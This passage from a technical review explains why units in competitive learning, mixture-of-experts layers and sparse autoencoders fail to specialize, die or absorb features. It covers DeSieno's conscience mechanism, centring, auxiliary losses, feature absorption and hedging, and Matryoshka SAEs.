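- About 12% handled very common tokens or fragments left by the tokenizer.
- About 65% were moderately polysemantic.

These labels describe what an expert adds to the model's predictions, which may differ from what activates the expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak also tested whether some of the labels were causally accurate. The table shows the relative change in the probability of words in the labelled category.

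| Intervention | Time expert | Geography expert |
|---|---|---|
| Steer routing toward the expert (median) | +321% | +56% |
| Block the expert | −34% | −23% |
| Rewrite the expert's output direction | – | −46% |

Blocking a random expert had no effect, and rewriting the geography expert did not change the predictions on unrelated prompts. These two tests are better evidence about single experts than steering, which changes the routing of every expert in the layer. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, apparently because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. The model had only 76 to 84 million parameters and was trained on text from Wikipedia.

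Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, went further and removed the nonlinear function from each expert. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ uᵢ (dᵢ · x)

where a separate gating network makes all but a few of the weights gᵢ zero. To choose among a million neurons, the gating network computes two lists of 1,000 scores and searches for the best pairs. Choosing different neurons for different tokens already makes the layer nonlinear. Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons made the model worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

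Schug studied interpretability in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Tokens with related roles tended to use similar sets of neurons. For example, the sets closest to the one for "dog" included those for "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse". When Schug ran prompts such as "The turtle was" with the neurons chosen for a prompt about a different noun, the prediction moved moderately toward the adjective that went with that noun. These results concern combinations of neurons and do not show whether each neuron has one meaning.

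Monet, a 2025 design by Jungwoo Park and collaborators, has a much larger pool of about 262,000 experts. Lasy and colleagues report that routing became more interpretable as the number of experts grew, but they caution that another design with a very large pool used more experts than is efficient. In Schug's comparisons, tiny experts improved perplexity for the same number of arithmetic operations, which suggests that they can be efficient, though current hardware may run such sparse layers less efficiently.

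### Does the size of the unit explain the disagreement?

The size of the experts partly explains how narrowly they specialize. If a layer has to handle 10,000 subjects, 32 experts must each cover more than 300 on average, and 1,024 experts about ten each. With 262,000, there are more experts than subjects. Small experts matter mainly because a model can fit more of them. This would explain why the large experts in gpt-oss-20b cover many subjects while some of Ternovtsii and Bilak's tiny experts cover one.

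It would also explain why most of those tiny experts stayed polysemantic. A layer with 1,024 of them has no more units than a modest MLP layer, so features can still far outnumber units. Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron example showed that mixed roles can be useful under such a shortage, even with strict winner-take-all. Making units smaller does not remove the shortage unless there are also enough of them.

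Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a specialty. Wang and colleagues looked for experts that match a problem or topic, while Herbst and colleagues looked for experts that match an operation, such as closing a bracket. An expert that closes brackets would be used in solutions to many different problems, so both findings could be true of the same expert.

There is still little direct evidence on the effect of expert size. Chaudhari and colleagues varied expert size while holding the total number of parameters fixed, but only in toy models. Ternovtsii and Bilak, and separately Schug, tested the interpretability of very small experts without comparing them with larger experts of the same design. Differences in data, model size and labelling method could therefore account for some of the apparent benefit of small experts.

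### Rewarding distinct roles directly

The load-balancing loss rewards even use of the experts but not clear roles. The Sparse Competitive Modules method of Rossigneux and Haroun rewards both. As described earlier, it divides a layer into modules and keeps only the most active one for each image. A softmax of the modules' activity gives each image x a set of probabilities q(x), and the extra loss is

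L = average of H(q(x)) − H(average of q(x))

H is entropy, which is zero when one module has all the probability and highest when the modules share it equally. Lowering the first term makes the choice of module for each image clearer. Raising the entropy in the second term spreads different images over different modules. The example below compares this loss with the load-balancing loss for two modules and two images.

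| Probabilities for image 1 and image 2 | Load-balancing loss, divided by α | Rossigneux and Haroun's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.0 | −0.37 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 1.8 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0 |

The load-balancing loss penalises collapse, but it is equally low whether experts have distinct roles or the routing is completely undecided. Rossigneux and Haroun's loss falls below zero only when experts have distinct roles.

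On ImageNet-100, the same 100 image classes as before, they measured how much the winning module reveals about an image's class. With four modules, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39. Their method scored 0.65, while an ordinary network scored 0.04, with its most active block of neurons counted as the winner.

They also trained a version with a learned router and standard load-balancing losses. With four modules, its results were similar to their method's. With 16 modules, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for their method, and its modules were less informative about the class.

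As the number of modules rose from 4 to 16, the score increased from 0.64 to 1.30, but the maximum possible score rose too. The score was 46% of the maximum with 4 modules, 43% with 8 and 47% with 16, so smaller modules did not make better use of the choice between them.

Modules with distinct roles could also still depend on each other. In the control described earlier, modules that had trained together did not work well alone. Conversely, when a network was trained with one active module in each of two layers, its accuracy fell from 59.4% to 36.2% when all the modules were switched on.

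Rossigneux and Haroun then removed one module at a time. In one layer, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points on the classes that mainly used the missing module and by 11 points on the others. But the gap between these drops was almost as large in an ordinary network divided into blocks. In the next layer, the gap was 18 points with their method and 7 in the ordinary network, which is better evidence that competition gave the modules distinct roles.

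Most of these results come from a small vision network with three convolutional stages and three hidden layers of 512 neurons. In limited tests on two other image models, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, the modules also specialized with little or no loss of accuracy. Rossigneux and Haroun did not test language models, where a token can belong to many categories at once. Choosing a single winning module for such a token would violate the condition of one cause per input.

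## Why do some units never win, and what brings them back?

In competitive learning, a unit that never wins never changes. Suppose all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and three units start at 0.3, 0.7 and 5. Every input is nearer to one of the first two units than to the third, so the third stays at 5 however long training lasts. *Bias Learning Rule (learncon)* (2005), a help page for MATLAB's Neural Network Toolbox, calls such units "dead neurons".

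A unit can also be dead because its weights are on the wrong inputs. Rumelhart and Zipser explain in *Competitive Learning* (1986) that their letter experiments needed an extra rule for this reason. The letters covered only part of the grid, so many inputs were never active. Each unit had a fixed total weight, and a unit that started with most of it on those inputs could lose to every other unit on every letter.

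### Moving the losers or the data

One of the two fixes Rumelhart and Zipser tried was "leaky learning", in which the losers also move toward each input, but at about a tenth of the winner's rate. A distant unit slowly drifts into the region where the inputs lie and starts to win some of them.

DeSieno (1988), in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, objects that leaky learning pulls every unit toward the average of all the inputs. The size of this effect depends on the number of units. If N units win equally often and losers learn at r times the winner's rate, the inputs that a unit wins determine only this share of its final position:

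1 / (1 + r(N − 1))

With r = 0.1, the winner's share of the learning is 91% with two units, 77% with four and 53% with ten. Leaky learning was therefore tolerable in Rumelhart and Zipser's groups of two and four, but r would have to be tiny in a layer with thousands of units.

Their other method gives each unit a threshold that rises when the unit wins and falls when it loses. The unit that exceeds its threshold by the most wins, so a unit that keeps losing eventually has a threshold low enough to win. They got similar results from both methods in their experiments, but warned that changing the thresholds might distort the learning.

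Robert Hecht-Nielsen moved the data instead. In his 1987 method, as DeSieno describes it, the network receives a mixture of each input x and a fixed vector v whose entries are all equal:

x′ = αx + (1 − α)v

At first α is near 0, so all the inputs are close to v. If the units also start near v, they are all close to the data. As α rises to 1, the inputs spread out to their true positions and draw the units with them.

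### DeSieno's conscience

DeSieno kept a record of how often each unit wins and used it to handicap the frequent winners. Each input leads to two competitions. The unit nearest to the input wins the first one, which only updates the record:

pᵢ ← pᵢ + B(yᵢ − pᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if unit i has just won and 0 otherwise, so pᵢ is a running average of its wins. DeSieno set B to 0.0001 to keep chance runs of wins from affecting the average much. Each of the N units then gets a bias

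bᵢ = C(1/N − pᵢ)

where C sets the strength of the conscience. The unit with the smallest value of ‖x − wᵢ‖² − bᵢ wins the second competition and moves toward the input.

DeSieno's tests used 15 units and C = 10. With these values, a unit that has never won has a bias of 0.67, and one that wins a fifth of the time has a bias of −1.33. The difference of 2 is larger than any squared distance in the tests, because all the inputs and units lay between 0 and 1. The unit that has never won therefore beats the other in the second competition, wherever it lies in that range.

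Each input was the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1, so most inputs were small. All 15 units started at 0.5, and ideally each would win on a fifteenth of the inputs. With the conscience, the units reached these equal shares within 3,200 steps. Without it, they had not reached them after 32,000 steps at the same learning rate. At two other learning rates, several units without a conscience had not won once by the end of the run.

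DeSieno then removed the inputs between 0.2 and 0.4. Without the conscience, only one unit crossed this gap, and it won every input below 0.2. If the remaining inputs kept their relative frequencies, about 69% of them were below the gap, so the 14 units above it shared the other 31%. With the conscience, the units spread over both sides. These were single runs on one-dimensional data, but the failure does not depend on chance, because once a unit is below the gap, it is nearer to the inputs there than any unit above the gap.

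Dlugosz, Talaska and Pedrycz (2010), in *Realization of the Conscience Mechanism in CMOS Implementation*, designed a low-power chip with a conscience mechanism. They note that dead neurons usually increase the quantization error, the clustering error that competitive learning lowers. The brain may have a mechanism similar to the conscience. In the cortical model of *Biologically inspired load balancing mechanism in neocortical competitive learning* (2014), lateral inhibition worked with a pathway through Martinotti cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. This pathway restrained the most successful regions so that others could fire.

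### Latents that are dead from the start

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained top-k SAEs with identical settings on several kinds of model. Almost no latents were dead in the SAE for GPT-2, a language model, while 72% were dead in the one for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

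A latent can be dead because its direction points away from the data. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. If a latent has a weight of 0.01 on the large entry, that entry adds about 10 to its score on every input. The other entries hardly matter by comparison, so the latent is always active, whereas one with a weight of −0.01 loses about 10 and is never active.

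For any data with mean μ, the score of a latent with encoder weights w splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is a fixed shift and the second is a signal that varies with the input. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ is the list of standard deviations of the entries of x. From γ they derive the share of latents that are dead before training begins:

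1. At the start, each w is a random direction of length 1. In d dimensions, the shifts of different latents follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of about ‖μ‖/√d. One latent's signal varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
2. In a sample of N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. (This C has nothing to do with DeSieno's.)
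3. A latent's score therefore never becomes positive if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives −C‖σ‖/‖μ‖, or −C/γ, so the share of such latents is Φ(−C/γ).
4. To be active in a top-k SAE, a latent also has to be among the k highest of n scores. When γ is large, the shifts almost completely determine the ranking. The latent then has to exceed a bar of about t_k‖μ‖/√d, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Its largest signal can make up for a shortfall of C‖σ‖/√d, so the share that never wins is Φ(t_k − C/γ).

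The number of dimensions cancels out of both formulas. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42, which gives the following shares.

| γ | Score never positive | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 91% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Extremely large | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the latents in the middle column. At γ = 15, only about 135 of the 8,192 latents ever win. In the extreme case, the same 64 latents win on every input.

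### How well γ predicts dead latents

On artificial data, the first formula closely matched the share of latents whose scores were never positive, and the second became accurate once γ was above 3. Simon and colleagues then measured γ and the initial share of dead latents in 454 model-layer combinations, covering language, vision, protein and genome models. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they ranked every case in the same order, was 0.82 for latents with no positive score and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top k. One layer in AlphaFold3 and one in the protein model ESM3 had a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead, as the formula predicts.

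The agreement depends on how researchers measure γ. Simon and colleagues first rescaled each token's vector to a standard size, because a few very large vectors would otherwise inflate σ. Without this step, the correlation across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model, was −0.61. The rescaling is justified because multiplying a whole vector by a positive number does not change which latents win. The formula for scores that are never positive also assumes that extreme signals are rare. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signals were typically 8 standard deviations above zero instead of 4.3, so some latents that the formula counts as dead stayed active.

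High death rates are not inevitable in language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model for which they trained full SAEs. These models were small, with fewer than half a billion parameters, and the researchers used one middle layer of each.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on a larger language model, Qwen3-8B. These transcoders resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Only 3.0–3.2% of latents were dead in the versions with top-k competition, compared with 41.2% in a JumpReLU version, even though the JumpReLU version used more active latents per token. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, and a penalty controls how many latents are active. Many latents died when the penalty reduced this number too quickly. Top-k competition therefore doesn't always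 produce many dead latents, and they can also arise without it.

### Which latents recover during training

A dead latent gets no gradient for its own encoder weights, so it can recover only if something else changes. Simon and colleagues followed this process on artificial data with γ = 20.

Latents that had positive scores but never reached the top k recovered within about 200,000 steps. At first, the latents that point toward the mean win on every input and learn to reproduce the mean. Their activities then shrink, and other latents can enter the top k.

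Latents with scores that are always negative depend on the SAE's bias, an adjustable vector that it subtracts from each input. Once the bias equals the mean, the harmful shift is gone. When the researchers froze the bias, none of these latents recovered. When the bias could learn, its progress depended on γ:

| γ | How much of the mean the bias had learned |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% within 200,000 steps |
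| About 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50–70% after 2 million steps |

At γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The bias learns slowly because a small change in a latent's weights is multiplied by the large input, while a change in the bias is not. The winning latents therefore learn the mean first, which removes most of the reconstruction error that would have trained the bias.

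Recovery also depends on the absolute size of the mean, which γ does not capture. The AlphaFold3 and ESM3 layers mentioned above had about the same γ, but the mean was about 160 times larger in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3.

### What the auxiliary loss can and cannot do

The usual cure in top-k SAEs is an auxiliary loss, known as AuxK. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used it for SAEs trained on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. If x̂ is the normal reconstruction of x, the loss has the form

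L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

The 512 dead latents with the highest scores produce ê, which tries to reconstruct the error that the active latents left. The weight β is 1/32. This way, dead latents can learn something that the active ones missed. Even so, the sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived all of them.

Simon and colleagues explain that the auxiliary loss gives no gradient to a latent with a negative score, because their SAEs apply a ReLU before the auxiliary reconstruction. The loss also did not speed up the learning of the bias, and it helped mainly by preventing new deaths. Some latents die when the early winners' activities shrink, because their scores fall below zero. At γ = 20 without the auxiliary loss, such deaths cancelled about half of the recovery among latents that had been losing the top-k competition. The auxiliary loss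 prevented most of these deaths at γ = 20 but not at γ = 30.

"Ghost gradients", an earlier method that sends an artificial gradient to inactive latents, have a similar weakness. The signal shrinks exponentially as a latent's score becomes more negative, so the latents furthest from activating get the weakest signal.

### Centring the data

If the distance between the data and the origin causes the deaths, subtracting the mean should prevent them. Simon and colleagues did this by setting the bias to the centre of the activations before training. The share of latents dead at the start fell from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In one ESM3 layer, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25% with the auxiliary loss, but almost none with centring.

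The revived latents were useful. The researchers counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent detected well in ESM3.

| Number of latents | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Centring the smallest SAE added 39 concepts, while making the uncentred SAE four times larger added only 12. The counts include only concepts that an earlier study had detected at least moderately well in a related model, so they don't measure how many of ESM3's concepts the SAEs covered. But the comparison between centred and uncentred SAEs is fair, and it shows that dead latents reduced the number of concepts the SAEs found.

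Centring can fail when a few tokens have extremely large vectors that distort the mean. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at the start without centring. Subtracting the mean raised this to 92%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, reduced it to zero.

Latents can also be dead from the start when nearly all the variance in the data lies in a few directions. In the genome model Evo1, four of 4,096 directions contained 99% of the variance. Latents that happened to line up with them had the largest scores on almost every input, and 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centring. Rescaling the data so that every direction had the same variance fixed this.

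Latents that start alive can still die during training. In a centred SAE with an activity penalty instead of top-k, the strongest penalty killed about 80% of them. A very high learning rate had a similar effect.

### Old cures and new ones

Each modern fix for units that never win resembles one from the 1980s. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point toward inputs with high reconstruction error.

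| Modern cure | Closest older cure | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | Leaky learning | Losers learn, but more weakly than winners | Dead latents learn the remaining error, not the whole input |
| Resampling | Conscience | A unit's record of wins decides whether it gets help | The latent moves in one jump, and nothing pushes latents toward equal use |
| Centring | Hecht-Nielsen's gradual spreading | Units and data start in the same region | The data move once and keep their shape |

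DeSieno objected that leaky learning draws losing units toward the average input. The auxiliary loss avoids this problem because it trains dead latents on the remaining error, and the active latents have usually accounted for the average input. But the auxiliary loss does not update latents with negative scores, whereas leaky learning can update any losing unit.

Centring prevents unit deaths caused by the data's position, but unlike Hecht-Nielsen's method, it does not draw the units toward the separate groups as those groups emerge. This may be why centring was not enough for Evo1, where the problem was the shape of the data.

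Of these pairs, resampling and the conscience mechanism differ most in what they reward. Resampling acts only on latents that have stopped winning, while the conscience mechanism, like a load-balancing loss, also penalizes units that win often.

### The cost of equal use

DeSieno wanted each unit to win equally often because knowing which unit won then gives as much information as possible about the input. The Neural Network Toolbox page lists equal winning as an advantage because a region with many inputs then attracts more units, which divide it into smaller parts. But someone who wants one unit per feature needs some units to win much more often than others.

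Suppose there are ten units and ten features, and each input contains one feature. One feature appears in 91% of inputs and the other nine appear in 1% each. If each unit specialized in one feature, one unit would win on 91% of inputs and the others on 1% each. If every unit has to win on 10% of inputs, about nine units must split the common feature into arbitrary pieces, leaving one polysemantic unit for all nine rare features.

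A weaker conscience might not solve this. If all the inputs with a given feature are identical and each unit specializes in one feature, the common feature's unit has a bias of C(0.1 − 0.91) and a rare feature's unit has a bias of C(0.1 − 0.01). These biases differ by 0.90C, so the rare feature's unit takes over the common inputs unless C is below D²/0.90, where D is the distance between the common feature's inputs and those of the rare feature.

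But C also has to be large enough to revive dead units. A unit that has never won and is at a distance R from the common inputs starts to win on them only if C is above R²/0.91. Both conditions can hold only if R is at most slightly larger than D, so no fixed C can both revive a very distant unit and preserve the specialists. One could start with a strong conscience and switch it off later, but it would have to be off before several units had settled on the common feature.

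Equal use would do even more harm in an SAE, because features of text differ so much in frequency. With 64 of 8,192 latents active on each token, equal use means each latent is active on 0.78% of tokens. A feature that appears in 10% of tokens would need about 13 latents. A latent for a feature that appears once in a million tokens would have to be active about 7,800 times per million, and nearly all of those activations would be wrong.

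Földiák's threshold rule has the same weakness. The auxiliary loss and resampling work better for features of unequal frequency, because they don't push a latent to become more active if it is already active even occasionally.

### Dead or only rare?

The auxiliary loss and resampling still need a rule for identifying dead latents, and a latent for a rare feature can look dead for a long time. Researchers usually count a latent as dead after it has been inactive for a set number of inputs. Suppose a latent is active exactly when its feature appears, and the feature appears once in a million tokens, about as rare as some of the people in Elhage and colleagues' example. If the appearances are independent, the chance that the latent stays inactive for T tokens is about exp(−T/1,000,000).

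| Test for a dead latent | Inputs without activity | Chance of counting the rare latent as dead |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, after training | 100,000 | 90% |
| Simon and colleagues, during training | 256,000 | 77% |
| MacMillan and Ouellette | 5 million | 0.7% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 8.2 million | 0.03% |

The real chances are probably higher for text, because a rare subject tends to appear many times in one document and then not at all for a long time. Zhuo and colleagues observed such bursts in their latents. Simon and colleagues defend their shorter test by showing that the share of dead latents levelled off at around 100,000 inputs. That is good evidence for their SAEs, which had 8,192 latents and therefore little room for very rare features. The result may not hold for SAEs with millions of latents.

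Mistaking a good latent for a dead one can destroy it, because resampling overwrites its weights and the auxiliary loss trains it on the reconstruction error left by the other latents.

Rare latents can also go silent after training. In one version, Zhuo and colleagues chose the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens during training. This is impractical once the model is in use, so each latent then gets a fixed threshold based on its weakest winning activity in each training batch where it was active. For a latent that is active mainly in bursts, those batches are unusually favourable to it, so the threshold is too high. The average number of active latents per token fell from 360 in training to 289 in use, and the bias was worst for rare latents. The unexplained share of the variance rose from 27.0% to 29.0%.

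## What happens to a real feature that loses the competition?

Limiting how many latents an SAE can use for each input can distort features even when no latent is dead, because training favours any rearrangement of features that lowers the reconstruction error or uses fewer latents. A feature that loses the competition is often still reconstructed, but by a latent whose label does not mention it.

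### How a specific latent silences a general one

Suppose a language model has a general feature f₁, "starts with S", and a specific feature f₂, the word "short". Their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. "Short" starts with S, so f₁ is present whenever f₂ is, but it also often occurs alone, as in "snake". If we ignore other features, the activation for "short" is f₁ + f₂ and the activation for "snake" is f₁.

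With one latent per feature, "short" takes two active latents. It takes only one if the "short" latent also carries the general direction.

| | Separate latents | Merged "short" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | f₁ | f₁ |
| Direction of latent 2 | f₂ | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
| Activities on "snake" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activities on "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both words perfectly. On "short", the merged version has one active latent instead of two and a total activity of 1.41 instead of 2, so a top-k limit and an activity penalty both favour it. Latent 1 still looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it stays inactive on "short", so an interpreter who trusts it will get a false negative.

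Inhibition in proportion to overlap, as in the locally competitive algorithm, predicts that latent 1 will be inactive on "short". The two directions in the merged version have an overlap of 1/√2, or 0.71. "Short" gives latent 1 an input of 1 and latent 2 an input of 1.41. Latent 2 then inhibits latent 1 by 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which cancels latent 1's input. This is correct for reconstruction, because latent 2 has already supplied f₁. With separate directions, the overlap would be zero and the same inhibition would leave both latents active, so the problem comes from the directions that sparsity favours.

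An SAE's latents have no inhibitory connections, but its encoder can learn the same effect. Latent 2's activity is √2(f₂·x), so the inhibition leaves latent 1 with

a₁ = f₁·x − (1/√2) · √2(f₂·x) = (f₁ − f₂)·x

An encoder with the weights f₁ − f₂ computes this in one step. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used the same encoder in a proof and named the effect feature absorption. They let the "short" latent carry a share δ of the general direction, from 0 to 1, and showed that reconstruction stays perfect while the average total activity is

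P(f₁ alone) + (2 − δ) · P(f₁ and f₂ together)

More absorption therefore always lowers the penalty. The formula lets the length of latent 2's direction vary. If that length is fixed at 1, more absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less.

Absorption can also be partial. In one of their small artificial tests, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then stayed active when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

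### Absorption in a language model

The "short" example comes from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 detected words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". The model could spell the word, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples) could identify its first letter from the model's activations.

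Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the probe's "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's choice of first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085.

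"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main latents were completely inactive and a single other latent clearly took over. Reading a latent's strongest activations cannot reveal absorption, because the words on which the latent wrongly fails to activate never appear among them. This method also concealed features in SoLU models.

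Feature splitting, in which a feature with one latent in a small SAE has several in a larger one, is milder than absorption. One SAE had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", and a reader who finds both has recovered the whole feature. Absorption leaves exceptions that follow no obvious rule, so there is no short list of latents to add back.

### When there are too few latents

Absorption requires a latent for each of the features involved. When an SAE has fewer latents than features, correlated features tend to merge. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on inputs made from two features. Ideally, the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2.

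A short calculation shows when it will not. Suppose the latent has an activity of 1 whenever feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. To minimise the squared error, the SAE's bias has to equal the average input without feature 1, and the latent has to add the difference between the averages with and without it. Relative to feature 1, the latent's direction then contains this much of feature 2:

P(feature 2, given feature 1) − P(feature 2, given no feature 1)

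| Relation between the features | Predicted amount of feature 2 | Result in the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | None |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | About a quarter |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | Positive, unless the activity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | Negative |

The rule for updating the winner in competitive learning has the same consequence, because a unit's weights settle near the average of everything present when it wins. In the second case, the measured amount is slightly higher than predicted because the latent also becomes more active when feature 2 is present. A stronger activity penalty did not help in the second and fourth cases, where the unwanted component doesn't make the latent active more often.

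To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had included directions that belonged to missing latents, they should lose those directions as the new latents learn them. The old latents did lose them at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and most strongly at 4,096 and below. In a separate case, the researchers added one latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets. Because narrow SAEs hedge more and wide ones absorb more, choosing a width is a compromise.

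### Too few or too many winners

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if k, the number of latents active per input, is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used 50 artificial features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with k = 11 learned the features exactly. With k = 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. With k = 5, every latent was a mixture.

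The mixtures lower the error because, when a feature is present but its latent is not among the winners, the winners can carry part of that feature. At five active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when k is too low, the true directions are not a local minimum of the error, so training leads away from them even if it starts there. This fits the earlier prediction that uniform competition uses one unit for a common combination of features.

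Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. When k is too low, an SAE with the correct features scores worse on this measure than one with the wrong features.

The starting number of active latents matters too. An SAE that began with 20 and gradually moved to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that began with two did not fully recover, so it is safer to start too high than too low.

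Nobody knows how many latents should be active in an SAE trained on a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating the number indirectly from the average overlap between latents' directions, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In tests with artificial features, the overlap was lowest at the true number. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents. Probes built from a few latents also worked best near 200, but many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active.

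This doesn't settle which k is best for reading latents one at a time. *A is for Absorption* found that single latents matched first letters best when roughly 25 to 100 latents were active, depending on the layer. The two studies used different SAEs, and a probe can combine latents that are each incomplete. There may also be no single best k, since at 750 active latents in Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed.

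### A benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test that combines these difficulties. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 present at a time on average. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, where a child feature can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings. For a single animal, for example, "dog" excludes "bird". Other features are correlated, and some are hundreds of times as common as others. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably also has more features than an SAE has latents.

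No SAE recovered the features cleanly. The best type detected individual features with an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes reached 0.974. The probes had labels and covered only the 4,096 most common features, so competition does not explain the whole gap. As the number of active latents rose from 15 to 45, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but gave more false alarms.

Matching pursuit SAEs choose one winner at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next, much like Mozer's stages. Because this accounts for overlap, it should avoid the false winners that top-k selects. These SAEs gave the best reconstruction and left no latents dead, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved but the match got worse, apparently because the SAEs used chance overlaps between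 features.

Choosing winners better therefore does not guarantee that training finds better directions. But the benchmark has four times as many features as latents, while the classical successes had at least one unit per cause. The benchmark result shows that overlap-matched selection cannot make up for a shortage of units, but it does not show that the method fails when there are enough.

### Letting the number of winners vary

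Top-k keeps the same number of latents for every token, although some tokens have more features than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead kept the n × k largest activities across a batch of n tokens. Some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Reconstruction was better than with ordinary top-k at the same average number of latents per token, but they did not test whether the latents were easier to interpret.

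BatchTopK removes the false assumption that every token needs the same number of active latents, but the incentive for absorption remains. If the "short" latent also encodes "starts with S", the separate "starts with S" latent can stay inactive, which lets another token in the batch use one more latent.

Cross-Layer TopK, the method of Zhuo and colleagues, varies the number of active latents by layer instead. Each token has 360 active latents, divided among 36 layers according to the latents' scores. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 latents, while the last layer received 0.9 on average. The unexplained share of the variance was 27.1%, compared with 27.6% when every layer had ten latents. It fell by up to 2 percentage points in 27 layers and rose in the last nine. A token with unusually many features still gets only 360 latents, so the fixed total can reward absorption.

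### Nested dictionaries, trees and graphs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change what training rewards. They arrange the latents in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over a few group sizes, such as 128, 512 and 2,048. Suppose the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", the smallest group cannot reconstruct f₁ there and the loss rises.

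However, each inner group of a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, which encourages hedging. Absorption gives the general latent's encoder a negative component of the specific feature, while hedging gives it a positive one. *Feature Hedging* gives the inner groups less weight in the loss so that the two errors partly cancel. With one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 made the latents nearly perfect. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several measures, but one set of weights cannot balance every pair of features. Matryoshka SAEs were the type that scored 0.88 in SynthSAEBench, despite relatively poor reconstruction.

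Other designs learn which latents are general and which are specific. HSAE and Tree SAE give each specific latent at most one parent. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced AG-SAE, which allows several parents because a word can both start with S and be an adjective. The paper compared the designs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The last column gives scores for automatically written descriptions of the latents.

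| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Absorption score (lower is better) | Description score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
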